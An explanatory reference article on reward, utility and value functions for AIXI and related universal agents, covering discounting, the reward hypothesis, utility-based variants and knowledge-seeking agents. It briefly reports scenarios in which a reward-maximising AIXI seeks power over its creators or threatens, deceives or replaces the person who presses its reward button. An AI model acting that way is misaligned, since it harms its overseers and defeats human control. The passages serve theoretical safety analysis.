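# Reward, utility and value functions for AIXI and other universal agents

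## How AIXI works and what its standard objective is

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. One is sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when the probability of every outcome is known. The other is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could have generated, without knowing which program it was. Hutter replaced the known probabilities with Solomonoff's predictions. AIXI therefore starts with no knowledge of its environment, learns how the environment responds to its actions, and chooses actions that maximize its expected total reward.

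Nobody can build AIXI, since no computer can work out its choices exactly, but it serves as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. According to the paper, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, though another agent may well do better in any single environment.

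AIXI takes its reward objective from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to reward that AIXI could maximise without changing how it learns and plans.

### Actions, percepts and environments

The agent and the environment take turns. At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, usually a number between 0 and 1. The sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes the agent and environment as two idealised computers. Each reads what the other writes but has a private work tape, so the agent knows the environment only through its percepts.

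Formally, an environment ν is a family of conditional probabilities, where ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. The only restriction is that a percept may not depend on later actions. Most work on reinforcement learning also assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov property). Hutter drops that assumption, so the whole history serves as the current state, and no state occurs twice.

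### The universal mixture

AIXI does not know which environment it faces. Its belief is a weighted sum of all the environments that a probabilistic program can generate:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on some fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. No environment in the class has weight zero, so enough evidence can eventually give any of them a high weight. The class contains exactly the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if it cannot compute how close each approximation is.

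AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. After a history, the new weight of an environment ν is its old weight times the probability ν assigned to the percepts received, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to them. Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's value under the mixture is therefore the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by these updated weights.

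He also proves that if the true environment is in the class, the agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth. The guarantee does not extend to policies the agent never tries. The agent may underrate such a policy, avoid it for that reason, and so never correct its estimate. An unlucky choice of initial weights can therefore keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, a known result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates.

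### Choosing an action

Given the mixture, AIXI plans by a rule called expectimax. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, the most it can expect to collect after a history h is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [ r(e) + V(hae) ]

where r(e) is the reward in percept e, ha is the history followed by action a, and V is zero once the last step is over. The agent takes the action that attains the maximum. Unfolded over all remaining steps, the rule alternates between maxima over actions and averages over percepts.

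Suppose the agent lives for two steps and can go left or right. Going left always gives a reward of 0.3. Under hypothesis A, going right never gives a reward, while under hypothesis B it gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The shortest program for B is one bit longer than the shortest program for A, so A has twice the weight. If we ignore the rest of the mixture, the weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

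One solves this by working backward from the last step. If the agent goes left first, it learns nothing about right. At the second step, going right has an expected reward of 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.25, compared with 0.3 for going left, so the agent goes left again, for a total of 0.6.

If the agent goes right first, it receives 1 with probability 0.25. That refutes A, so going right again is worth 0.75 and the expected total is 1.75. With probability 0.75 it receives nothing. Bayes' rule then lowers the weight of B from 1/3 to 1/9, which makes going right worth only 1/12, so the agent chooses left for a total of 0.3. The average is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.6625.

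So AIXI goes right, even though left has the higher expected reward on the first step alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that the model needs no separate bonus for exploration, because trying the unknown arm is worthwhile whenever the information is likely to be useful later. Once the agent is certain enough, it stops exploring.

### Reward, return, value and utility

These four words are easy to confuse, and the literature does not always distinguish them. A reward is a single number in a percept, and it comes from outside the agent. Hutter expected that people would eventually supply it, acting as the part of the environment that tells the agent what is good and bad.

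The return is the discounted sum of rewards, γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …, where the discount γₜ sets how much a reward at step t counts. The discounts must have a finite sum, since otherwise an endless stream of bounded rewards could add up to infinity. The discount is part of the agent's objective, and changing it can change which action is best. In the two-step example, both rewards counted in full, but if the second counted for less than 4/9 of the first, going left at once would be better.

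A value function gives the expected return of a policy in an environment, from a given history onwards. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the expectation is needed because environments are noisy and policies are often random, so an agent cannot maximise the return itself. Many papers divide the value by the sum of the remaining discounts, which keeps it between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of policies. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses these definitions.

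Some ways of discounting future rewards make an agent's preferences change as time passes. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but a month later would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next, in an environment where the reward grows the longer the agent waits to collect it. At every step the agent plans to wait once more and collect at the next, so it never collects anything.

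An agent's plans provably stay consistent over time in all environments exactly when the discounts it uses at a later time are proportional to the original ones. Fixing one discount γₜ for each time step t of the agent's life is enough. If the discount may depend only on the delay before a reward, only geometric discounting (γ, γ², γ³, …) works.

A utility function is part of the agent's design. It assigns a score to a whole history, or to a whole world, and the agent maximises the expected score. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to use such utility functions. The return is then one possible utility function, the discounted sum of the rewards in a history. Other utility functions may ignore the rewards, and the percepts need not contain any.

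Suppose an agent plays chess on a computer, and an operator types in a reward of 1 after each win. If she types a 1 by mistake after a loss, the return goes up, but a utility function that counts the wins visible on the observed board does not change. These terms can differ in older papers. Hutter in 2007, for example, used "utility" for the sum of rewards and "value" for its expectation.

### Why the mixture is only a semimeasure

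In ordinary probability theory, the chances of all the ways in which a sequence can continue add up to the chance of the sequence so far. For AIXI's mixture they can add up to less, and this makes it a semimeasure. The missing part at a history is the semimeasure loss:

loss at x = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa)

with the sum running over all the symbols a that could come next.

Probability is lost because some programs stop producing output. A program that reads random coin flips and writes out percepts may halt after some flips, or compute forever without writing anything more. The probability of those flips then goes to no continuation of the percept sequence.

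A simple example uses a binary sequence and no actions. A program reads one coin flip, then either runs forever without output if it is tails or copies out further coin flips forever if it is heads. The empty sequence has probability 1, since every output begins with it. The sequences "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each, so the loss at the empty sequence is 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. The two continuations of "0" have probability 1/8 each, which adds up to the full 1/4, so there is no loss at "0". Wyeth and Hutter use the same semimeasure as their first example.

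Bayes' rule takes account of such a gap. If the defective program and one that copies out coin flips from the start have equal prior weight, their weights after one symbol are 1/3 and 2/3, because the defective program gave that symbol probability 1/4 and the other gave it 1/2.

No algorithm can filter out all the defective programs. A program that has been silent for a million steps may write its next symbol one step later or never, and by the halting problem, no general procedure can tell which. So although an algorithm can list all the probabilistic programs, it can't list only those that go on predicting forever. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) draws the formal consequence that no lower semicomputable mixture both covers all computable probability measures and is itself a proper measure.

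The lost probability affects what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 would have value 2 if the interaction never ended, but the chance of receiving the t-th percept is only (1/2)ᵗ, so the value drops to 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. The standard value function adds no reward for percepts that never arrive. This fits Martin, Everitt and Hutter's proposal to interpret the missing probability as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting it as ignorance about how the history continues, and valuing the history by its worst continuation. Here even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 has value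 4/3, more than always taking action 1.

### Five tests for an objective

Call an objective for a universal agent coherent if it passes these tests:

1. Expected utility is a definite number for every policy in every environment the agent considers.
2. Some policy attains the highest expected utility, so that there is a best policy to speak of.
3. A plan that is best now is still best when the agent reaches the later histories it planned for.
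4. A history that breaks off after finitely many steps has a score, or a stated rule does the work of one.
5. Some program can approximate the value, with estimates that approach the right number if it runs long enough.

The discounted return does well on the first four. The sum is bounded, a history that breaks off keeps the reward collected so far, and plans stay consistent because each step's discount is fixed once. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a best policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discounts have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

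The fifth test is harder. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can converge on AIXI's exact choices, even with unlimited time to revise its answer. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and such ties are difficult to detect. An agent that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best value avoids the problem, provided we define value step by step as above.

These tests don't show whether the objective is a good one. An agent could maximise the number of zeros in its observations, suitably discounted, and pass them all. Whether the score tracks what the designer wanted and whether an agent that pursues it is safe are separate questions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the standard objective is safe. They write that maximising its return would arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

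## The case for keeping a reward signal

Reward has remained the standard objective despite such doubts, for reasons that go back to Hutter's original description of the designer's problem. Hutter holds that AI systems should be useful to people and that nearly every facet of intelligence amounts to maximising some utility function. Except in special cases, however, the designer knows neither this function nor the environment the agent will meet. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define.

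A reward signal lets the designer leave the goal undefined. A supervisor who cannot define good driving can still reward the agent when it drives well. The agent then learns what she rewards the same way it learns how the car responds. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's initial beliefs cover all computable reward functions as well as all computable dynamics.

Another reason Hutter reserves part of the percept for reward is that the exchange of symbols alone does not determine whether the agent or the environment is the pupil. He wants people to dictate to the agent what is good, "not the other way round".

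A reward signal also makes the theory general. Hutter recasts sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning from examples as reward problems. Any task can be treated this way if a computable rule assigns its rewards, including tasks that require cooperation with other agents. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used this idea to define an agent's intelligence as a weighted average of its expected reward across environments. No agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure. In a 2026 paper, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, still define AIXI by a scalar reward and use the measure to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale. An agent built to maximise something else could score badly on that scale however competent it was.

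Much of the learning theory concerns reward too. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also from 2026, describes the first agent that provably comes close to optimal behaviour in general environments without building a model of them. For each action, the agent predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. After H steps, it adds up the rewards it received and compares the total with its prediction. If its hypotheses include the true one, its value eventually stays within a margin of the best possible, and the designer can make that margin as small as she likes. The method works because the agent observes its rewards. If it had a utility function that depended on facts it never observes, it would have nothing to check its predictions against.

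The case for keeping a reward signal assumes that someone can judge the agent's behaviour at each step, even if she cannot say in advance what she is looking for, and that the agent does not seize the reward channel.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claimed in his reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy held that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

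Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. They work out what a goal must be like for it to hold. A goal, in their account, is a ranking of prospects, and a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories. They require five things of the ranking:

1. Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
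3. Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking satisfies them exactly when some utility function u on histories orders all prospects by their expected utility. The fifth axiom is new. Written in terms of u, it says

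u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A is the prospect A with the step t put first. Now let B be the empty history, and give it utility 0. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A). The utility of the whole is then a reward for the first step, r(t) = u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the equation again to each later step yields a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that such an r and γ exist exactly when the ranking satisfies all five axioms. The reward is what the field calls a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action.

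Each axiom excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable and incommensurable goals. Two virtues, for example, are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Goals are incommensurable if they share no common scale.

Independence excludes some goals that set a limit on an average. Suppose a taxi must maximize its earnings while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns 3 but exceeds the budget by 1, so A is better. Plan C earns nothing and uses 1 less than the budget. Now suppose the taxi flips a coin to choose between A and C, or between B and C. The mixture of A and C earns 0.5 on average, while the mixture of B and C earns 1.5 and uses exactly the budget, so the mixture with B is better even though A is better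 than B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

The fifth axiom excludes goals in which earlier events change which option is better. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes having the same meal twice in a row, and so prefers Chinese food after an evening of pizza. With a Markov reward, adding that first evening to both options only multiplies the difference between their values by a factor between 0 and 1. This cannot reverse the sign of the difference, so no Markov reward for tonight's meal can express the diner's preference. More generally, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments no Markov reward captures a given task, although efficient algorithms can determine whether one exists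 and, if so, construct it.

This restriction does not carry over to AIXI. The environment may compute rewards from the whole history, so the reward for tonight's pizza can depend on last night's dinner. The first four axioms are then enough, at least for finite histories, because the reward at each step can be the utility of the new history minus the utility of the old one. Bowling and colleagues note that the hypothesis holds trivially when rewards are defined this way. They object, however, that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent may not have. This objection does not apply to AIXI, which remembers its whole history.

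Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, examines how much memory preferences of this kind require over a finite number of steps. In the worst case, the agent must remember the entire history. Often it can merge two histories, provided they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever common plan follows, and remain equivalent after every common next step. The diner would have to remember at least last night's meal.

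Two other assumptions fail for AIXI. Bowling and colleagues rank finite histories, whereas AIXI may run forever. Their test for comparing two policies that never stop is whether one is at least as good as the other at every length from some point on. If one policy leads after every odd number of steps and the other after every even number, this test cannot rank them. The axioms also assume that a prospect's probabilities add up to 1, but those in AIXI's mixture can add up to less. Discounting solves the first problem, because it gives every endless stream of bounded rewards a definite total.

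### Discounts and horizons

Without discounting, an agent that receives 1 at every step and an agent that receives 1 at every second step both collect an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. Even if every total is finite, there may be no best policy. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent collects a single reward, which is 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 if it stops one step later, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that does not discount always gains by waiting one more step, yet if it waits forever it earns nothing. With the discounts 1, 0.9, 0.81, …, the options are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075, 0.583 and less after that, so the best plan is to wait two steps and take 3/4.

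Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists in any environment if the discounts have a finite sum and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Their proof uses the fact that two policies that act alike for long enough have almost the same value. If no reward exceeds 1, everything after step n can change the total by at most γₙ₊₁ + γₙ₊₂ + …, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the discounts have an infinite sum, they must restrict the result to environments in which expected future rewards shrink to zero. Legg and Hutter had earlier proposed dropping the discount and building any preference for early or late rewards into the environment. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, and it allows more complex preferences, but an explicit discount lets the operator directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

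The simplest discount counts all rewards fully up to a fixed step m and ignores the rest, so the designer must know the agent's lifetime in advance. A moving horizon, with which the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, avoids this requirement but can make the agent wait forever, as the two-step agent described earlier does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such failures to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. The horizon can also grow over time, but according to Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent that plans at step k for everything up to step k² can perform very poorly.

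Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls smoothly with the delay, also produces reversals like the earlier one between 100 and 110 dollars. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a choice between 20 dollars and 50 dollars three weeks later. If a reward d weeks away has the weight 1/(1 + d), then three years (156 weeks) before the first payment, the 20 dollars are worth 20/157 ≈ 0.13 and the 50 dollars are worth 50/160 ≈ 0.31. On the day of the first payment, they are worth 20 and 50/4 = 12.5. The preference switches one week before the first payment, when both are worth 10.

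The example also shows why consistency requires proportional discounts. From three years away, the later payment has 157/160 ≈ 0.98 of the weight of the earlier one. On the day, it has only 0.25. Any two payments whose ratio lies between 0.25 and 0.98 will produce a reversal, and here the ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. Lattimore and Hutter's proof works in the same way. Write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Proportional discounts then mean that for each k there is a positive number αₖ with

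dₜᵏ = αₖ · dₜ¹ for all t ≥ k

If the condition holds, moving from step 1 to step k multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number, so their ranking cannot change. If it fails, the relative weight of at least one pair of dates has changed. An agent choosing between a reward at one of those dates and a reward at the other will then reverse its preference if the ratio of the rewards lies between the old relative weight and the new one.

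The condition allows an agent to become more patient as it ages. Suppose an agent weights a reward in week t of its life by 1/t². If it is offered 20 dollars in week 1 or 50 in week 4, it takes the 20, because 50/16 is only about 3. If it is offered 20 dollars in week 157 or 50 in week 160, it prefers the 50, and it still does when week 157 comes. Its preference between any two given payments stays the same over time.

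| Discount | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Finite sum | Consistent plans | How far ahead the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | yes | yes | less and less |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | yes | no | always H steps |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no | no | without limit |
| Geometric | γᵗ, with γ below 1 | yes | yes | always equally far |
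| Power | 1/tᵝ, with β above 1 | yes | yes | further with age |

Hutter measures foresight by the effective horizon, the number of future steps that hold half of the remaining discount weight. For geometric discounting, his *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the constant ln(1/2)/ln γ, about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. With the weights 1/t², the effective horizon roughly equals the agent's age. A geometrically discounting agent playing slot machines with unknown odds has no reason to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefit would come too late to count. It may settle on an inferior machine, and its losses then grow in proportion to time. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a small environment whose rules the agent knew, and reproduced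 some of the theoretical results.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent gives the first three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 8, or take 1 and choose again at the second step. It would most like to collect 1, 1 and 3, worth 9. But at the second step it will weight the two remaining steps 3 and 1, and will prefer an immediate 3, for a total worth only 5 by the original weights. The agent takes the 4 because it foresees this. Such games can have several solutions with different rewards, which Lattimore and Hutter count as another reason to use consistent discounts.

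Small inconsistencies in how an agent discounts future rewards do little harm. The agent's loss, measured by its initial weights, is provably at most the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. For an agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step but looks only 50 steps ahead, the loss is at most about 0.05, compared with a maximum possible discounted reward of about 9.

### Paying out a utility function as rewards

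The following derivation is this reference's own. It extends to infinite histories the payment rule that Bowling and colleagues give for finite ones.

Suppose that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that u is a continuous utility function on infinite histories. For a finite history h, let m(h) be the lowest utility among all its infinite continuations, which is the score the agent has already secured. Write hₜ for the history after t steps and h₀ for the empty history. At step t, pay the agent

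rₜ = m(hₜ) − m(hₜ₋₁)

No payment is negative, because each step rules out some continuations and adds none, so the lowest score among them cannot fall. The first n payments add up to m(hₙ) − m(h₀), since all the terms in between cancel. Finally, continuity means that for large n all continuations of hₙ have almost the same utility as the history that actually unfolds, so m(hₙ) approaches u. Therefore

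u(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = m(h₀) + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

The starting score m(h₀) is the same for every policy, so as long as the interaction never ends, the policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest expected utility. The rewards need no discounting, because their total cannot exceed the range of u.

Suppose a robot's utility is 1/t if it delivers a parcel at step t, and 0 if it never does. Before delivery, the worst continuation is that the parcel never arrives, so the secured score is 0. Delivery at step t raises the score to 1/t, and the robot receives 1/t as a single reward.

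The utility function must be continuous. Suppose the utility is 1 if a lamp stays lit forever and 0 otherwise. The lamp may still go out however long it has burned, so the secured score stays at 0 and the agent never receives any reward, even if the lamp does stay lit forever. The agent could instead receive 1 at the start and lose 1 when the lamp goes out, but negative rewards change how much it values an early end to the interaction.

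The parcel example also shows that rewards may take infinitely many values, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* and much other work assume a finite set of rewards. In this case, spreading the reward over time solves the problem. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from delivery onwards, and the discount at step t is 1/(t(t + 1)). If delivery happens at step t, the discounted rewards add up to exactly 1/t.

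Someone must also compute the payments from the history, which is a harder requirement. For the parcel she needs only a clock, but in general she must find a minimum over infinitely many continuations. If a program can only approximate u from below, it can also approximate each secured score from below. But each payment is the difference between two secured scores, so the program's estimate of a payment may be too high or too low, and the program cannot determine which.

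The two kinds of agent still behave differently after the conversion. An agent with u built in can compare histories it has never seen, so it may plan a delivery before its first parcel arrives. AIXI sees only the rewards and starts with every computable reward rule as a hypothesis. It has to receive some rewards before it can tell that parcels matter.

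## Utility defined on what the agent does and sees

Several researchers have proposed giving the agent a built-in function u that scores every possible history of actions and percepts, so that the agent does not have to learn its goal from rewards.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, AIXI's planning rule hardly changes:

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · V(hae), if h has fewer than m steps

V(h) = u(h), if h has m steps

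AIXI's rule adds a reward at every step, whereas this rule scores the complete history once, at the end. If u(h) is the sum of the rewards in h, both rules give the same actions, so AIXI is a special case.

### From effects to histories

Nick Hay worked out an early version in a talk at the University of Auckland. In *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005), he describes AI as making things that achieve what we want. He represents what we want by an "effect", a variable E in the environment. For an air conditioner, E is the room's temperature over time. In the most general case, E is the state of the universe for the next T years. A utility function U scores each possible value of E.

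The agent has to infer E from its complete history. At the end of the agent's life, Hay's planning rule therefore uses the score

u(h) = Σ P(E | h) · U(E)

with the sum running over all possible effects. A utility function on the outside world thus becomes a utility function on histories once we average over what the agent does not know.

One of Hay's examples is a thermostat whose loss at each step is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature. If its thermometer is perfect, the history already contains E. Suppose instead that the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and that, when the thermometer reads 20, the room is at 20 half the time, at 18 a quarter of the time and at 22 a quarter of the time. The expected loss for a step with that reading is then 2 instead of 0.

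A reward-seeking agent fits the same scheme, with the sequence of rewards as E. It doesn't need to infer E, because the rewards are part of its history. Hay considers this convenient, since an agent that never observes E cannot check P(E | h) and learn from its errors. He still rejects reward as the objective, because a reward-seeking agent achieves what we want only if something in the environment reliably ties the rewards to the things we care about. If that connection is imperfect, we get what we wished for rather than what we want, which Hay calls the genie problem.

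Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) drops the separate effect and defines the utility function directly on histories. Dewey called the result an observation-utility maximiser, although its utility function depends on actions as well as observations. His formula is the planning rule given above. He also showed that such an agent can match any policy A. If u(h) is 1 when every action in h is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise, an agent that maximises u behaves exactly like A.

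The construction works for a policy that plays chess well, one that plays badly and one that does nothing. Knowing that an agent is an observation-utility maximiser therefore doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we also know u. The construction doesn't help a designer either, because this u contains a full description of A, and anyone who could write it down could run A directly.

In 2012 Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research organisation, proposed the same substitution for AIXI. Mennen (2012) writes in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility value for the whole sequence of actions and observations. She did so because an agent can abuse rewards. If AIXI receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, it may threaten Bob, deceive him or replace him with someone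 else. She wanted the agent's planning to depend instead on patterns in the environment that people value.

Heinisch conceded that naming those patterns is strictly harder than giving rewards, because the designer must know the utility function in advance, but she thought the approach strictly safer. Both claims need qualifying. Since u can be the sum of the rewards, a designer who switches to utility functions loses no options, and the task becomes harder only if the designer chooses to describe the patterns directly. The best utility function is at least as safe as a sum of rewards, but the one the designer actually writes down may be less safe.

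Her version has the technical advantage that no one has to fix the highest and lowest utility in advance. AIXI's rewards need such limits because they are part of its percepts, and it has only finitely many possible percepts. With a fixed lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many histories, so the expected utility is always finite. Heinisch, however, regarded the finite lifetime as a very problematic assumption.

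### Orseau's four agents

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring used the freedom to choose u to compare different kinds of agent. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, obtained reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents from one general agent by changing only its utility function and the weights it puts on future steps. A companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gives the formulas and asks which of the four would deceive its own senses. In the notation used here, their general agent computes

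Vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · Vₜ(hae)

Here t is the step at which the agent chooses, |h| is the length of the history h, and ρ is the agent's belief, which for AIXI is the universal mixture. The function u scores the history after every step, as a reward would, and the horizon function w weights each step's score. Hay, Dewey and Heinisch score only complete histories, which is the special case where w is 1 at the last step and 0 before it.

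| Agent | Score u(h) | Weight of a step k, seen from step t |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward in h | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the agent reaches its goal at the last step of h, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

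The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and it judges success by its observations alone. The weight it gives to reaching the goal halves with every step of delay, so it favors reaching it sooner. Reaching the goal in three steps is worth 1/8, and reaching it in five is worth 1/32. The agent therefore prefers a 30 percent chance of reaching the goal in three steps, worth 0.0375, to the certainty of reaching it in five, worth about 0.031.

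The prediction-seeking agent always guesses the percept that its beliefs make most likely. Ring and Orseau estimate that the agent makes about −log ρ(q) errors in total in an environment generated by a program q, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With the usual weights of 2^(−program length), that is about 100 errors for a 100-bit program. The agent scores best when its percepts are easy to predict, so it has a reason to seek monotonous ones.

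The knowledge-seeking agent does the opposite, scoring a history h by −ρ(h). In this model the hypotheses are deterministic programs, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of those still consistent with h. Every percept that contradicts some of them lowers ρ(h) and raises the score. The general definition requires scores between 0 and 1, so −ρ(h) does not fit, but 1 − ρ(h) would fit and lead to the same choices.

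The weights in the table matter as much as the scores. Of the four agents, only the goal-seeking agent has weights that guarantee consistent plans by Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The knowledge-seeking agent values only what it will know m steps from now. In a world with a single experiment to perform, it loses nothing at any step by waiting until the next one. Ring and Orseau break ties between equally good actions alphabetically, so if waiting comes first, the agent never performs the experiment. The moving horizon causes this problem, as it did for the two-step agent described earlier, and a fixed lifetime removes it.

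### How to score knowledge

Orseau introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) because he did not consider AIXI fully autonomous. AIXI needs a teacher to supply rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore its world as well as possible. He placed this agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's induction, which predicts without acting.

Suppose such an agent has one step left and two hypotheses, A with weight 3/4 and B with weight 1/4. It can run a test, which returns 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true, or it can wait, which returns 0 in either case.

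If it waits, both hypotheses survive, so ρ(h) = 1 and the score is −1. If it runs the test, it sees a 0 with probability 3/4, which leaves only A and gives a score of −3/4. With probability 1/4 it sees a 1, which leaves only B and gives −1/4. The expected score is

−(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = −0.625

so the agent runs the test. Researchers call this the square knowledge-seeking agent, after the squared probabilities.

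The Shannon version, also called the entropy-seeking agent, replaces −ρ(h) with −log₂ ρ(h), the surprise of the history in bits. Waiting gives 0 bits. The test gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits with probability 3/4 and 2 bits with probability 1/4, an average of 0.81. The logarithm has the advantage that surprises add up from step to step, while the square score can hardly improve once ρ(h) is close to zero.

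Both scores reward uninformative observations when the environment includes random events. For example, the agent might have a third action that shows it a fair coin toss, regardless of whether A or B is true. The agent learns nothing about the two hypotheses from the toss, but each outcome has probability 1/2, so the expected square score is −0.5 and the expected surprise is 1 bit. Both agents prefer the coin to the test and keep watching it as long as it is available.

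Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by scoring the change in the agent's beliefs instead of its surprise. Write w(ν) for the weight of a hypothesis before the action and w(ν | h) for its weight afterwards. The information gained is

I(h) = Σν w(ν | h) · log₂( w(ν | h) / w(ν) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent is named KL-KSA after it. A coin toss leaves all the weights unchanged, so every logarithm is zero and the agent gains nothing. After the test, one hypothesis has weight 1 and the other 0, and the average gain is 0.81 bits.

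| Action | Expected square score | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | −0.625 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Wait | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Watch the coin | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

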